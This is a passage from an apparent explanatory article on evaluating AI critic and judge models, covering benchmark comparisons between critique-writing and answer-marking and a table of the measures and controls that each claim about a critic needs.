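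Critics also rank differently when they give marks than when they write critiques. In the same benchmark, Claude-instant-1 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on written critiques (5.88 against 5.21), but its marks for answers agreed less with people's (a correlation of 42.8 against 51.4). InternLM2-20B beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on both tasks but was far worse at marking other critics' critiques (4.0 against 28.7), where its score was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

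The measures sometimes agree. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared model judges that gave the verdict before the critique with judges that gave it afterwards or gave only a verdict. Judges that gave the verdict first were the most accurate in five of eight settings, and the downstream model that relied on them also performed best. But judges that gave only a verdict were the most repeatable.

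### Matching the measure to the claim

Critic A would suit a system that tries again after any flag, as long as A doesn't flag too many sound answers, while Critic B would suit a programmer who has to read every comment. The table lists the measure and controls required to support each common claim about a critic.

| Claim | Measure | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| "Tells flawed answers from sound ones" | Accuracy on flawed answers and on sound ones, reported separately | The scores of a critic that flags everything and of one that flags nothing |
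| "Finds bugs" | Root-cause recall, together with the number of invented flaws and nitpicks | Sound answers; natural flaws as well as planted ones; a grader tested on critiques with false reasons; critics compared at a similar number of reported flaws |
| "Helps reviewers" | Known flaws that people catch, or right decisions they make, when they see the critiques | Reviewers without critiques; the critic alone; equal time; a count of the invented flaws that reviewers accept |
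| "Improves answers" | Right answers after revision, with fixes and breakages counted separately | Direct revision; fresh attempts with the same amount of computation; the same reviser for every critic; answers that were right to begin with |
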